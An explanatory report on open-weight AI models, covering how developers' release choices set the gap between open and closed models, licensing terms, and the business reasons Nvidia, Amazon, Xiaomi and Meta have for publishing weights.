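# How AI developers' release decisions shape what open-weight models can do

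## What open weights are and who decides to release them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, instead send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that trail those systems by some months. The best published model is the most capable AI that a hospital, a rival company or a criminal can run without asking anyone's permission. Training such a model costs so much that few organisations attempt it, so what open-weight AI can do depends on which of them choose to publish.

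### Weights and what a download allows

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that combines them with input text. During training, an algorithm processes enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's output. This takes a great deal of time and computing power. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, requires only the weights and enough hardware, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original.

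The file can be very big. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison of open-weight models by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, and running the model requires a cluster of data-centre chips. Only 104 billion of those parameters are active for any one piece of text, because the model contains many specialised blocks ("experts") and uses a few at a time. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters determines how much computation each word takes. At the other end of the list, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and fits on a single powerful graphics card.

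Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private data without sending that data anywhere. They can study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to improve it at a particular job. They can also distil it by training another model on its outputs, though people do this to closed models too because it doesn't require the weights. And they decide which uses to allow. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI, observed that users of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would meet no friction with many requests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses.

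Customers use a closed model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The developer can refuse a request, filter an answer, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Meta gave its open model, Muse Spark Open, extra safety training because people would be running it without the filters that surround Meta's own service, according to the model card quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. A developer also can't take a release back once copies are in circulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

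Many people use open-weight models without downloading anything. Any company with the hardware can host a model and sell access to it, unless the licence forbids it. These companies are resellers, and the licence term for their business is "Model as a Service". Artificial Analysis lists 29 providers for GLM-5.3, including its Chinese developer, Z.ai, but only Tencent itself for Tencent's Hy4.

Downloaded weights are also only part of a finished product. *What comes next with open models* (2026), an essay on Lambert's site Interconnects, divides an AI system into weights, tools such as web search and a place to run code, and a "harness" that joins the two into something usable. Closed developers build all three to fit together, but open-weight models have to work with whatever tools and hardware people use. Two models that score equally when only their weights are tested may therefore not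 be equally useful in practice.

### Open-weight, open-source and the licences

People often call open-weight models open-source, as Artificial Analysis notes on its comparison page. But open-source software comes with its source code and permission to use it for any purpose. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the code used to train it, and most developers of leading open-weight models keep at least the data private. In its Openness Index, Artificial Analysis gives up to 6 points for a model's availability and licence, and up to 12 for disclosure of the data, methods and code behind it.

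The licence determines what a downloader may legally do. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, including resale, without payment. A revenue-sharing licence keeps the weights free for most users but requires large resellers to negotiate a payment. Other licences ban commercial use or list forbidden uses. A single licence can combine these terms. Muse Spark Open's licence has a revenue threshold and an acceptable-use policy, and Lambert considers the policy alone enough to disqualify the model as open-source.

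It is unclear how much such terms matter in practice. No court has ruled on Meta's licence, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A large cloud company with lawyers will probably pay for a licence or avoid the model, while an anonymous downloader has much less to fear from breaking the terms. In this report, any model with published weights counts as open-weight, whatever its licence.

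### The range of release choices

The company that trained a model decides whether to release its weights, within any limits its government sets. It has options besides releasing them fully or not at all.

A developer can publish the weights of its flagship, meaning its most capable model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It can also publish a smaller model and keep the flagship closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores the open model at 141 on a general capability index and GPT-5 at 150. Or the developer can publish an older model. Muse Spark Open came out when Muse Spark 1.3 already existed, and Lambert thinks it is most likely a retrained version 1.2.

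A developer can also sell access first and publish the weights later. For example, Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to paying customers in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. A developer can also publish the weights under restrictive terms, or withhold them and offer only hosted access. Some models never reach the public. Epoch's database lists these as "unreleased", and they include a mathematics system from Google DeepMind.

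Several of these choices have much the same effect for the user. Releasing a six-month-old model amounts to delaying its release by six months, and releasing a small model is similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 points, roughly level with o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had been selling since January 2025. People who downloaded gpt-oss-120b in August therefore got about what OpenAI's customers could already buy half a year earlier.

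### A simple model of the open frontier

Call the most capable open-weight model available on a given date the open frontier. It is a maximum:

*Open frontier = the highest capability among all published models.*

How far it trails the best closed model, the open-closed gap, depends on two numbers for each developer that publishes. One is its lag in building, the number of months by which its best model trails the best closed one. The other is its delay in publishing. Whichever developer has the smallest sum sets the gap:

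*Gap in months = the smallest value of (lag in building + delay in publishing).*

In a hypothetical example with three developers, the best closed model scores 100 points today, and the top closed score rises 2 points a month. Alder builds models 3 months behind the best closed laboratory and publishes at once, so its newest open model scores 94. Birch builds models only 2 months behind but waits 4 months to publish, so its newest open model is 6 months behind and scores 88. Cedar is 8 months behind and publishes at once, so its newest open model scores 84. The open frontier is therefore Alder's 94, and the gap between open and closed models is 3 months, or 6 points.

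If Cedar stops publishing, nothing happens to the frontier. Birch could stop too and nobody would notice, as long as Alder carries on.

Now suppose Alder stops publishing models instead. Its last model remains on thousands of hard drives, so the open frontier stays at 94 until Birch catches up. Birch's published models need three months to climb from 88 to 94, and by then the best closed model has reached 106. Over those three months, the gap between open and closed models gradually widens from 3 months to 6, an increase equal to Alder's lead over Birch. The gap then stays at 6 months because Birch's models now set the open frontier.

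But if Birch drops its 4-month delay, the gap shrinks to 2 months, smaller than it was under Alder. A company can quickly change its policy of delaying releases, whereas catching up in building models takes much longer because it requires acquiring chips, money and skill.

The example treats the developers as independent, but real developers build on each other's published work. Moonshot published two of Kimi K3's design changes as papers with code, which *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* counted as a gain for all developers. When such a company stops publishing, the remaining developers may also build more slowly.

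### How wide the gap is

Measuring the gap requires a common scale, and people in the industry often quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the largest knowledge-work test, a model must produce finished documents for a simulated office project with thousands of source files. In the main coding test, it must make changes to real open-source projects. A 3,000-question test of factual knowledge deducts points for made-up answers.

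Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index with 46 points as of early December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 57. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes the index, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 59.4, about 13 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scores can be compared only within one version of the index. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July on a different set of tests, so its successor's 46 does not mean that Moonshot's models have got worse.

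One can convert a gap in points into time by looking up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June for GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, and found that it matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. That is the gap on release day, when it is smallest, and it widens until the next good open release.

Epoch AI averages over those ups and downs. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test favors the open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the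 older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the older leader's, the average gap grew to six months.

That estimate, from May, is Epoch's latest for general ability. An earlier one, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists newer, larger results for particular skills, including about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months in hacking-related abilities in October.

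All these numbers probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public benchmarks. *What comes next with open models* put the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout, because public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' improvements, but that range is one analyst's judgement and isn't based on a calculation. Epoch's own list of limitations also suggests a larger gap, partly because closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so four months looks like a lower bound.

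### The main publishers

The table shows the main publishers in early December 2026, with the models and scores that Artificial Analysis lists. Muse Spark Open is missing from that list, but Lambert placed it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October.

| Developer | Country | Main business | Latest leading open model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | AI models and the Kimi assistant | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
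| Tencent | China | Games, social media, cloud | Hy4 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | AI research and models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 |
| Z.ai | China | AI models | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | US | AI startup | Inkling 2 Small | 31 |
| Xiaomi | China | Phones, appliances, cars | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 |
| Mistral | France | AI models for businesses | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Online retail, cloud | Qwen3.8 27B | 20 |
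| Reflection | US | AI startup | Beam 1.0 | 18 |
| Nvidia | US | AI chips | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 |
| Meta | US | Social media, advertising | Muse Spark Open | not listed |

Moonshot leads Tencent by 11 points and trails the best closed model by slightly more. The next five developers are within 5 points of one another. The low scores near the bottom partly reflect model size. Qwen3.8 27B has about a hundredth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 120 billion, is also small for this group.

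## Nvidia and Amazon: free models that help sell computing

Nvidia and Amazon publish model weights, but they make most of their AI revenue from computing. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, and Amazon rents out computers, some of which use chips it designed. A company that depends on model fees loses customers when it gives its best model away, but Nvidia and Amazon may gain some, because everyone who runs a free model needs hardware.

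### Cheap complements

People in the software industry call this strategy "commoditizing the complement", after Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, wanted to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. A product's complement is something people buy to use with it, as drivers buy petrol for their cars. Spolsky wrote that "demand for a product increases when the price of its complements decreases". So a company gains by making its complements as cheap as possible, and they are cheapest when many competitors sell indistinguishable versions. *Laws of Tech*, a history of the idea, names the 1999 book *Information Rules*, by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, as a likely influence on Spolsky.

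One of Spolsky's examples is the IBM PC. IBM built it from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual explaining how they connected, so that other manufacturers could make add-in cards. The cards became cheap and plentiful, which made the PC more attractive. But Microsoft then licensed its operating system to every company that made a compatible computer, and the PC became a commodity too. Microsoft wanted PCs to be cheap because they were a complement to its software.

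AI models and computing are complements in the same sense, so a company that sells one wants the other to be cheap.

### How much a free model could add

Suppose that a customer pays *c* for the computing behind a task and *m* for the model, so the task costs *m* + *c*. Somebody then publishes an equally good model, *m* falls to zero and the task costs only *c*. How much more the customer buys depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which says how strongly purchases respond to price. If *e* is constant, sales of computing grow by a factor of

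*((m + c) / c)^e*

When the model costs as much as the computing, making the model free halves the price of the task. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, sales grow to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times their previous level. The price of computing stays the same, so revenue from computing grows by the same factor.

| Model fee before the release | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
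| A tenth of the computing cost | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.15 times |
| Half the computing cost | 1.22 times | 1.50 times | 1.84 times |
| Equal to the computing cost | 1.41 times | 2.00 times | 2.83 times |

The publisher collects only part of this. In a market where customers spend $10 billion a year on computing, they spend $18.3 billion more after the release in the table's best case. If the publisher wins 30% of the extra sales and keeps half of that as profit, it earns about $2.7 billion, enough to pay for a model that cost $1 billion to build. If the model fee was only a tenth of the computing cost, the same company earns about $0.2 billion and loses money on the project. Rival computing companies get the other 70% of the extra sales without paying for any of the training.

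The calculation also assumes that customers can buy as much computing as they want, which they can't in late 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, described computing as so scarce that even start-ups that host open models struggle to get chips. When supply is fixed, a free model can't increase the volume sold. Customers instead bid up the price of computing until the task costs about what it did before, so in the example where *m* equals *c*, revenue doubles but rises no further. The extra money goes to whoever holds the chips. Lambert noted that hosts of open models were charging large margins, so some of the gain probably goes to them instead of the chip maker.

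A further problem, perhaps the most serious, is that a release lowers the price of models only if nobody has already published one that is just as good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is free to download, and Nvidia profits whenever somebody runs it on Nvidia's chips. Another free model that is no better is useful mainly to customers who can't or won't use a Chinese one.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

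Nvidia's open language models are called Nemotron. The third generation came in three sizes: Nano in December 2025, then Super, with 120 billion parameters, and then Ultra, with 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, announced Ultra in a keynote at the end of May 2026. Ultra scored 48 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) ranked it first among American open-weight models, 9 points ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B.

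Nvidia publishes much more than weights. Super came with its training datasets and the recipes for using them, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI. The material Interconnects lists includes worked examples of reasoning and code, human ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning exercises whose answers a program can check. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an August 2026 Interconnects essay, says Nvidia releases its training code and all the data it legally can. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April allows commercial use and modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the models' output.

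Releasing this much makes sense for a company that sells chips across the industry. A firm that downloads finished weights needs hardware to run them, and a firm that uses the data and code to train its own model needs hardware for both training and serving. Nvidia also has little reason to care which cloud company hosts a Nemotron model, as long as that company buys Nvidia's chips.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI developers that work with it on open models. The members include Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines, which all publish their own models and are the kind of customer Nvidia wants more of.

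Interconnects put Nvidia's reported spending on open models at $26 billion, without saying over how many years. If Nvidia kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need $52 billion in sales it wouldn't otherwise have made to recover that sum. Nobody outside the company can easily measure those extra sales, and Nvidia may find it hard too.

Nvidia has another reason to spend the money, even if total demand for computing stays the same. It wants to avoid selling most of its chips to a few very large customers, because they can design their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designing a chip costs $5 billion and saves a company 20% of what it would have paid Nvidia. The project pays off only for a company that would otherwise spend more than $25 billion. If two AI developers each spend $50 billion, both have a reason to design their own chips. If a hundred companies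 each spend $1 billion, none of them does, and Nvidia keeps the whole $100 billion. This reasoning matches Lambert's account of Nvidia's financial interest in open models. It also explains why Nvidia publishes data and code, since a company that can build its own model has less need to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nvidia's executives give a third reason, which is that training models helps the company design chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Turing Post that Nemotron's first purpose was to make it possible for Nvidia "to continue to exist as a company". A chip takes years to design, so its designers have to know what future models will need, such as how few digits of precision a calculation can use before the model gets worse. Companies such as Google and Meta know some of the answers but guard them closely,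 so Nvidia trains large models itself to find out.

By itself, this is a reason to build models but not to publish them. But if Nvidia would have trained Nemotron anyway, the extra sales have to cover only the cost of releasing and supporting it, and possibly of making it better than chip research requires. The release could then be a good investment even if those sales would not repay the full $26 billion.

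Nvidia also continues to sell to the closed developers, and Huang's public position suits a company that supplies both open and closed developers. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," he said at the company's GTC conference, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned in November 2026, and Lambert called it a major setback for open models in the United States. Nvidia's financial interests had not changed, but Lambert saw open models as a founder's personal bet. He thought the payoff was too distant and uncertain for a company that now had to first steady itself and deliver chips to its customers, and he expected the funding to "very likely dry up".

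Besides money, Lambert worried about losing Huang's political influence, which Huang had been willing to use on behalf of open models. Lambert expected them to need it because he thought a serious cyberattack involving a popular Chinese open-weight model would eventually happen, and legislators might respond with hasty restrictions on all open models. He named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely to replace Huang as an advocate for open models, but he didn't have much confidence in any of them.

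Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he had left, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). His return removes the immediate reason to expect cuts, but the dependence on one person remains, and his position is less secure than it seemed in October. After Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December about chip smuggling, lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue, according to Newsweek. Being under investigation probably leaves him with less influence to use in support of other people's models.

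Huang's return doesn't affect the financial question either. Interconnects argued in August, before the resignation, that open-source AI was becoming dependent on Nvidia's money and that Nvidia had to see profits from it within a few years. Huang can protect an unprofitable project for longer than a new chief executive could, but probably not indefinitely.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon published its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and Amazon designed it for programming and other long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Amazon (2026) calls it "fully open-weights". The files are on Amazon's public page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under Amazon's own licence.

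KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) explains that the licence lets people use Ergo commercially, modify it, and pass on or sell the result. The main restriction is that a company offering Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon if its whole corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Every large cloud company is over that limit, however little it earns from Ergo. A firm that builds Ergo into its own customer-support chat does not need this contract. An acceptable-use policy that applies to everyone forbids removing the model's safeguards, but versions without them were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after the release.

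The reseller clause shows how Amazon's interest differs from Nvidia's. Nvidia can profit when a Nemotron model runs in almost anyone's data centre, but Amazon profits from hosting only in its own. Amazon therefore lets customers run Ergo themselves but restricts how rival clouds can sell it. The clause raises Amazon's share of the extra sales in the earlier calculation.

Few customers will run Ergo themselves. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, and KIberblick reports that it needs at least four or eight current Nvidia data-centre chips, depending on the type. It is easier to use Amazon's own service, Bedrock, which charges $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output (a token is a word or part of a word). Fried (2026) pointed out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon, unlike a company that only makes models, can give Ergo away and still make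 money by running it.

Amazon has tuned Ergo for its own Trainium chips to make its service the most attractive place to run the model. On Trainium3, Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of comparable models. A version that adds a new chip for generating text reaches 2,200, but it is only in limited preview. The biggest performance claims depend on this hardware, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Someone who runs the downloaded weights on other hardware gets the same answers more slowly. According to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026), Amazon plans to tune other companies' models for the new chip too, so Ergo also serves as a demonstration of the hardware.

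Amazon is a huge buyer of Nvidia's chips, but it has designed its own to replace some of them and now publishes a model that runs best on the replacements. This is what Nvidia fears. Nvidia's chips are a complement of Amazon's cloud, just as IBM's computer was a complement of Microsoft's software.

Ergo also gives Amazon something to sell to companies that want an open model but not a Chinese one. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open model from a "trusted, U.S. based organization". Amazon already earns revenue from hosting Chinese models, Claude and GPT. But Anthropic presumably gets part of what a customer pays to use Claude, whereas Amazon keeps the full payment if that customer switches to Ergo. Amazon would benefit from this even if cheap models didn't increase the total demand for computing.

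In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri says that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone". He is right about closed models, but Ergo ranks higher among open ones than his comment suggests. KIberblick gives Ergo's Artificial Analysis score as 38, which is 3 points above Tencent's Hy4, and lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The best open model from a developer other than Moonshot is therefore now American. The score may slightly understate Ergo's ability, because Artificial Analysis includes images in some of its tests for models that accept them, and Ergo reads only text.

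Kimi K3.1 Pro is still ahead of Ergo, so Ergo does not advance the open-weight frontier. It would have done so if Moonshot had never published its models.

### Xiaomi's phones and cars

Xiaomi, which makes phones, household appliances and cars, publishes a family of models called MiMo. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8 on the index in June 2026, nearly 6 points more than Nemotron 3 Ultra had scored a week earlier, according to the copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The argument that Nemotron helps sell chips applies less well to MiMo and Xiaomi's devices. If the AI features of a $400 phone would otherwise cost its owner $20, making them free lowers the total price by about 5% and, at an elasticity of 1.5, raises sales by about 8%. But Xiaomi could get the same increase by putting a closed model in its own phones at no charge, and published weights are just as useful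 to other phone makers. A better reason to publish them would be to attract engineers, or outside developers who build for Xiaomi's devices, though how much either matters to Xiaomi is a guess.

### Good models or the best ones

Until Ergo, the American companies that sell computing had published models well behind the best Chinese ones. In the same June ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48, and the gap is much larger in the kind of work companies now want from AI. On DeepSWE, a public test of programming tasks, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo and 3.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, but the choice of settings is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap. Nemotron 3 Ultra came much closer to Ergo on a test of professional office work, scoring 78.7 against Ergo's 86.2.

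Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, blamed a shortage of talent in a podcast that Lambert quoted in November. He said the best researchers work at the leading closed developers and the rest are spread over a hundred start-ups, so a few billion dollars isn't enough to beat Moonshot. Lambert agreed that Nemotron had fallen short despite having strong people and the right ambition. Two weeks later Amazon released Ergo, the first product of a model "production line" that it had begun building about eleven months earlier. Ergo is some evidence against Patel's view, because it shows that a company with enough money and chips can reach second place fairly quickly, though Moonshot is still first.

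The companies' motives probably matter too. A company that sells computing wants a model that runs fast and cheaply on its hardware and is good enough for a large volume of work. On Amazon's private set of programming tasks, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo also solved more of the tasks, 65.4% to 58.6%, but they come from Amazon's own businesses, and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ron Diamant, an Amazon vice president for chips, told TechCrunch that the company's engineers like Claude in some cases and use Ergo where time and cost per task matter most.

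A free model can help sell computing without matching the best closed models. It lowers the price of every task it can do, and routine tasks may make up most of the volume. The last gains in capability are the most expensive to build and add only the hardest tasks, which customers would otherwise pay a closed developer to do. A company that cares only about extra computing sales should therefore stop well short of the frontier.

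Nvidia's goal of having many customers instead of a few is harder to achieve. If the most valuable work needs the best models and only closed developers have them, those developers will earn most of the money and place most of the chip orders, however many good free models exist. To prevent this, somebody has to publish models close to the frontier and keep doing so as costs rise. Interconnects estimated that the returns from this would have to grow in proportion to what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from their APIs. It considered it more likely that open-model developers would stop trying to match closed models and specialise in work such as repetitive business tasks on a company's private data, where models can be small, cheap and easy to modify. Amazon could do well in such a market. Nvidia would sell chips there too, but would still depend on a few large customers.

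## Meta: from open to closed and partly back

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. When it began publishing weights in 2023, it had no chip or cloud business for a free model to support, yet it became the best-known open developer in the West. In April 2026 it launched a new model without publishing the weights. In August it began publishing weights again, but not those of its best models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave reasons for each decision, some of which fit the company's actions better than others.

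### Llama and the 2024 letter

Meta called its open models Llama. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the first version to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had put a copy on a public file-sharing network. Llama 2 came out that July with a licence that allowed commercial use. A year later Meta published Llama 3.1. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was Meta's flagship, and anyone could download it on the day Meta announced it.

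In a letter published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg explained why Meta could release its model without hurting its business. A company like OpenAI loses customers if it gives its model away. But "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", he wrote, so releasing a model did not reduce Meta's revenue. He also expected AI development to stay so competitive that no single model would give its owner much of an advantage, so rivals would gain little from having Meta's.

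He also expected Meta to benefit. The company had already saved billions of dollars by publishing the designs of its servers and data centres, because suppliers adopted them as a standard and made the parts cheaper. He hoped that outside developers would likewise improve Llama and build tools for it. And he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. The complement argument made earlier about chips applies here to Meta's apps.

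This reasoning works only while Meta uses the model in its products rather than selling it. Zuckerberg seems to have known this. A few months before the letter, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion. He replied that the company would have to evaluate that over time, and pointed out that Meta doesn't publish Instagram's code.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

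Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and announced a third, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Meta entered a special version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That version ranked second. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

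Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI. At the time, a Meta executive called this "simply not true" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different versions of the model for different tests. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

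Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. Meta probably withheld it mainly because it was disappointing, not because of any view about openness.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta then hired researchers from other laboratories with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new team had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model. Meta said that its position on open source was unchanged, but that it expected to train "a mix of open and closed models".

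In his second letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call that day, he gave investors two practical reasons for caution: the largest models had become too big for most outsiders to run, and publishing them might mostly help competitors. A year earlier, he had argued that competitors would gain very little.

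The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, which put it in the top five, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta did not publish the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described Muse Spark as the first Meta AI model without open weights. Many developers who had built products on Llama were worried.

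But from the first day, Meta presented the closed release of Muse Spark as temporary. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish a version of the model under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg also promised "new open source models" in the Muse family, in a post quoted by Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

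In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and sold developers access to it through an API, charging less than most competitors. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI analysis, quotes Zuckerberg calling competitors' pricing "very extreme", with "very high margins". In 2024 he had said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Now that Meta was selling access, giving away its best model could reduce its sales.

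### Muse Glimmer and the August essay

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that runs on a computer with a single graphics card. Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse Spark and published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". Meta released them a little over nine weeks later.

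Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words with the release. In 2024 he had mainly argued that openness cost Meta little money and was useful to it, but this essay was about power. He argued that if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, or if "AI itself" does, everyone else will be worse off, so advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to extracts in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that their success would shift power towards large institutions.

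Taken literally, this is an argument for publishing the best model, because someone with Glimmer on a home computer gains little power relative to a company with a far stronger system. Zuckerberg could reply that people also benefit from using a strong model through Meta's apps, but then they depend on Meta, which can change or withdraw the model. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), in September he called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them. He presumably meant releasing them to customers in any form, since a month later Meta launched its own strongest model without releasing the weights.

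Meta launched that model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. Lambert judged Muse Wonder similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at launch, then the likely basis of Muse Spark Open |
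| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published at once |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published at once |

### What Meta published in October

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It accepts images and sound as well as text, and Meta built it mainly for programming and long tasks that it carries out on its own.

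The name doesn't reveal which closed model it corresponds to. Because it came out after version 1.3 and scored lower, many observers suspected that it was version 1.3 and that the extra safety training had damaged it. Lambert inferred that it was version 1.2. Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to publish 1.2. If Lambert is right, the safety training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from Meta's PyTorch team, which maintains widely used software for training models, strongly supports his inference.

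According to the same post, Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first, on a very large amount of text and other data, produces the base model and usually takes most of the computing. In the second, called post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and finish long tasks. If the two models share a base, version 1.3 is better mainly because of its post-training. Other companies can do their own post-training on the published weights, and Meta supplies software for it. They don't have Meta's data or methods, but they can start from the same base model, so Meta holds back less by keeping 1.3 closed than readers might assume from the version numbers.

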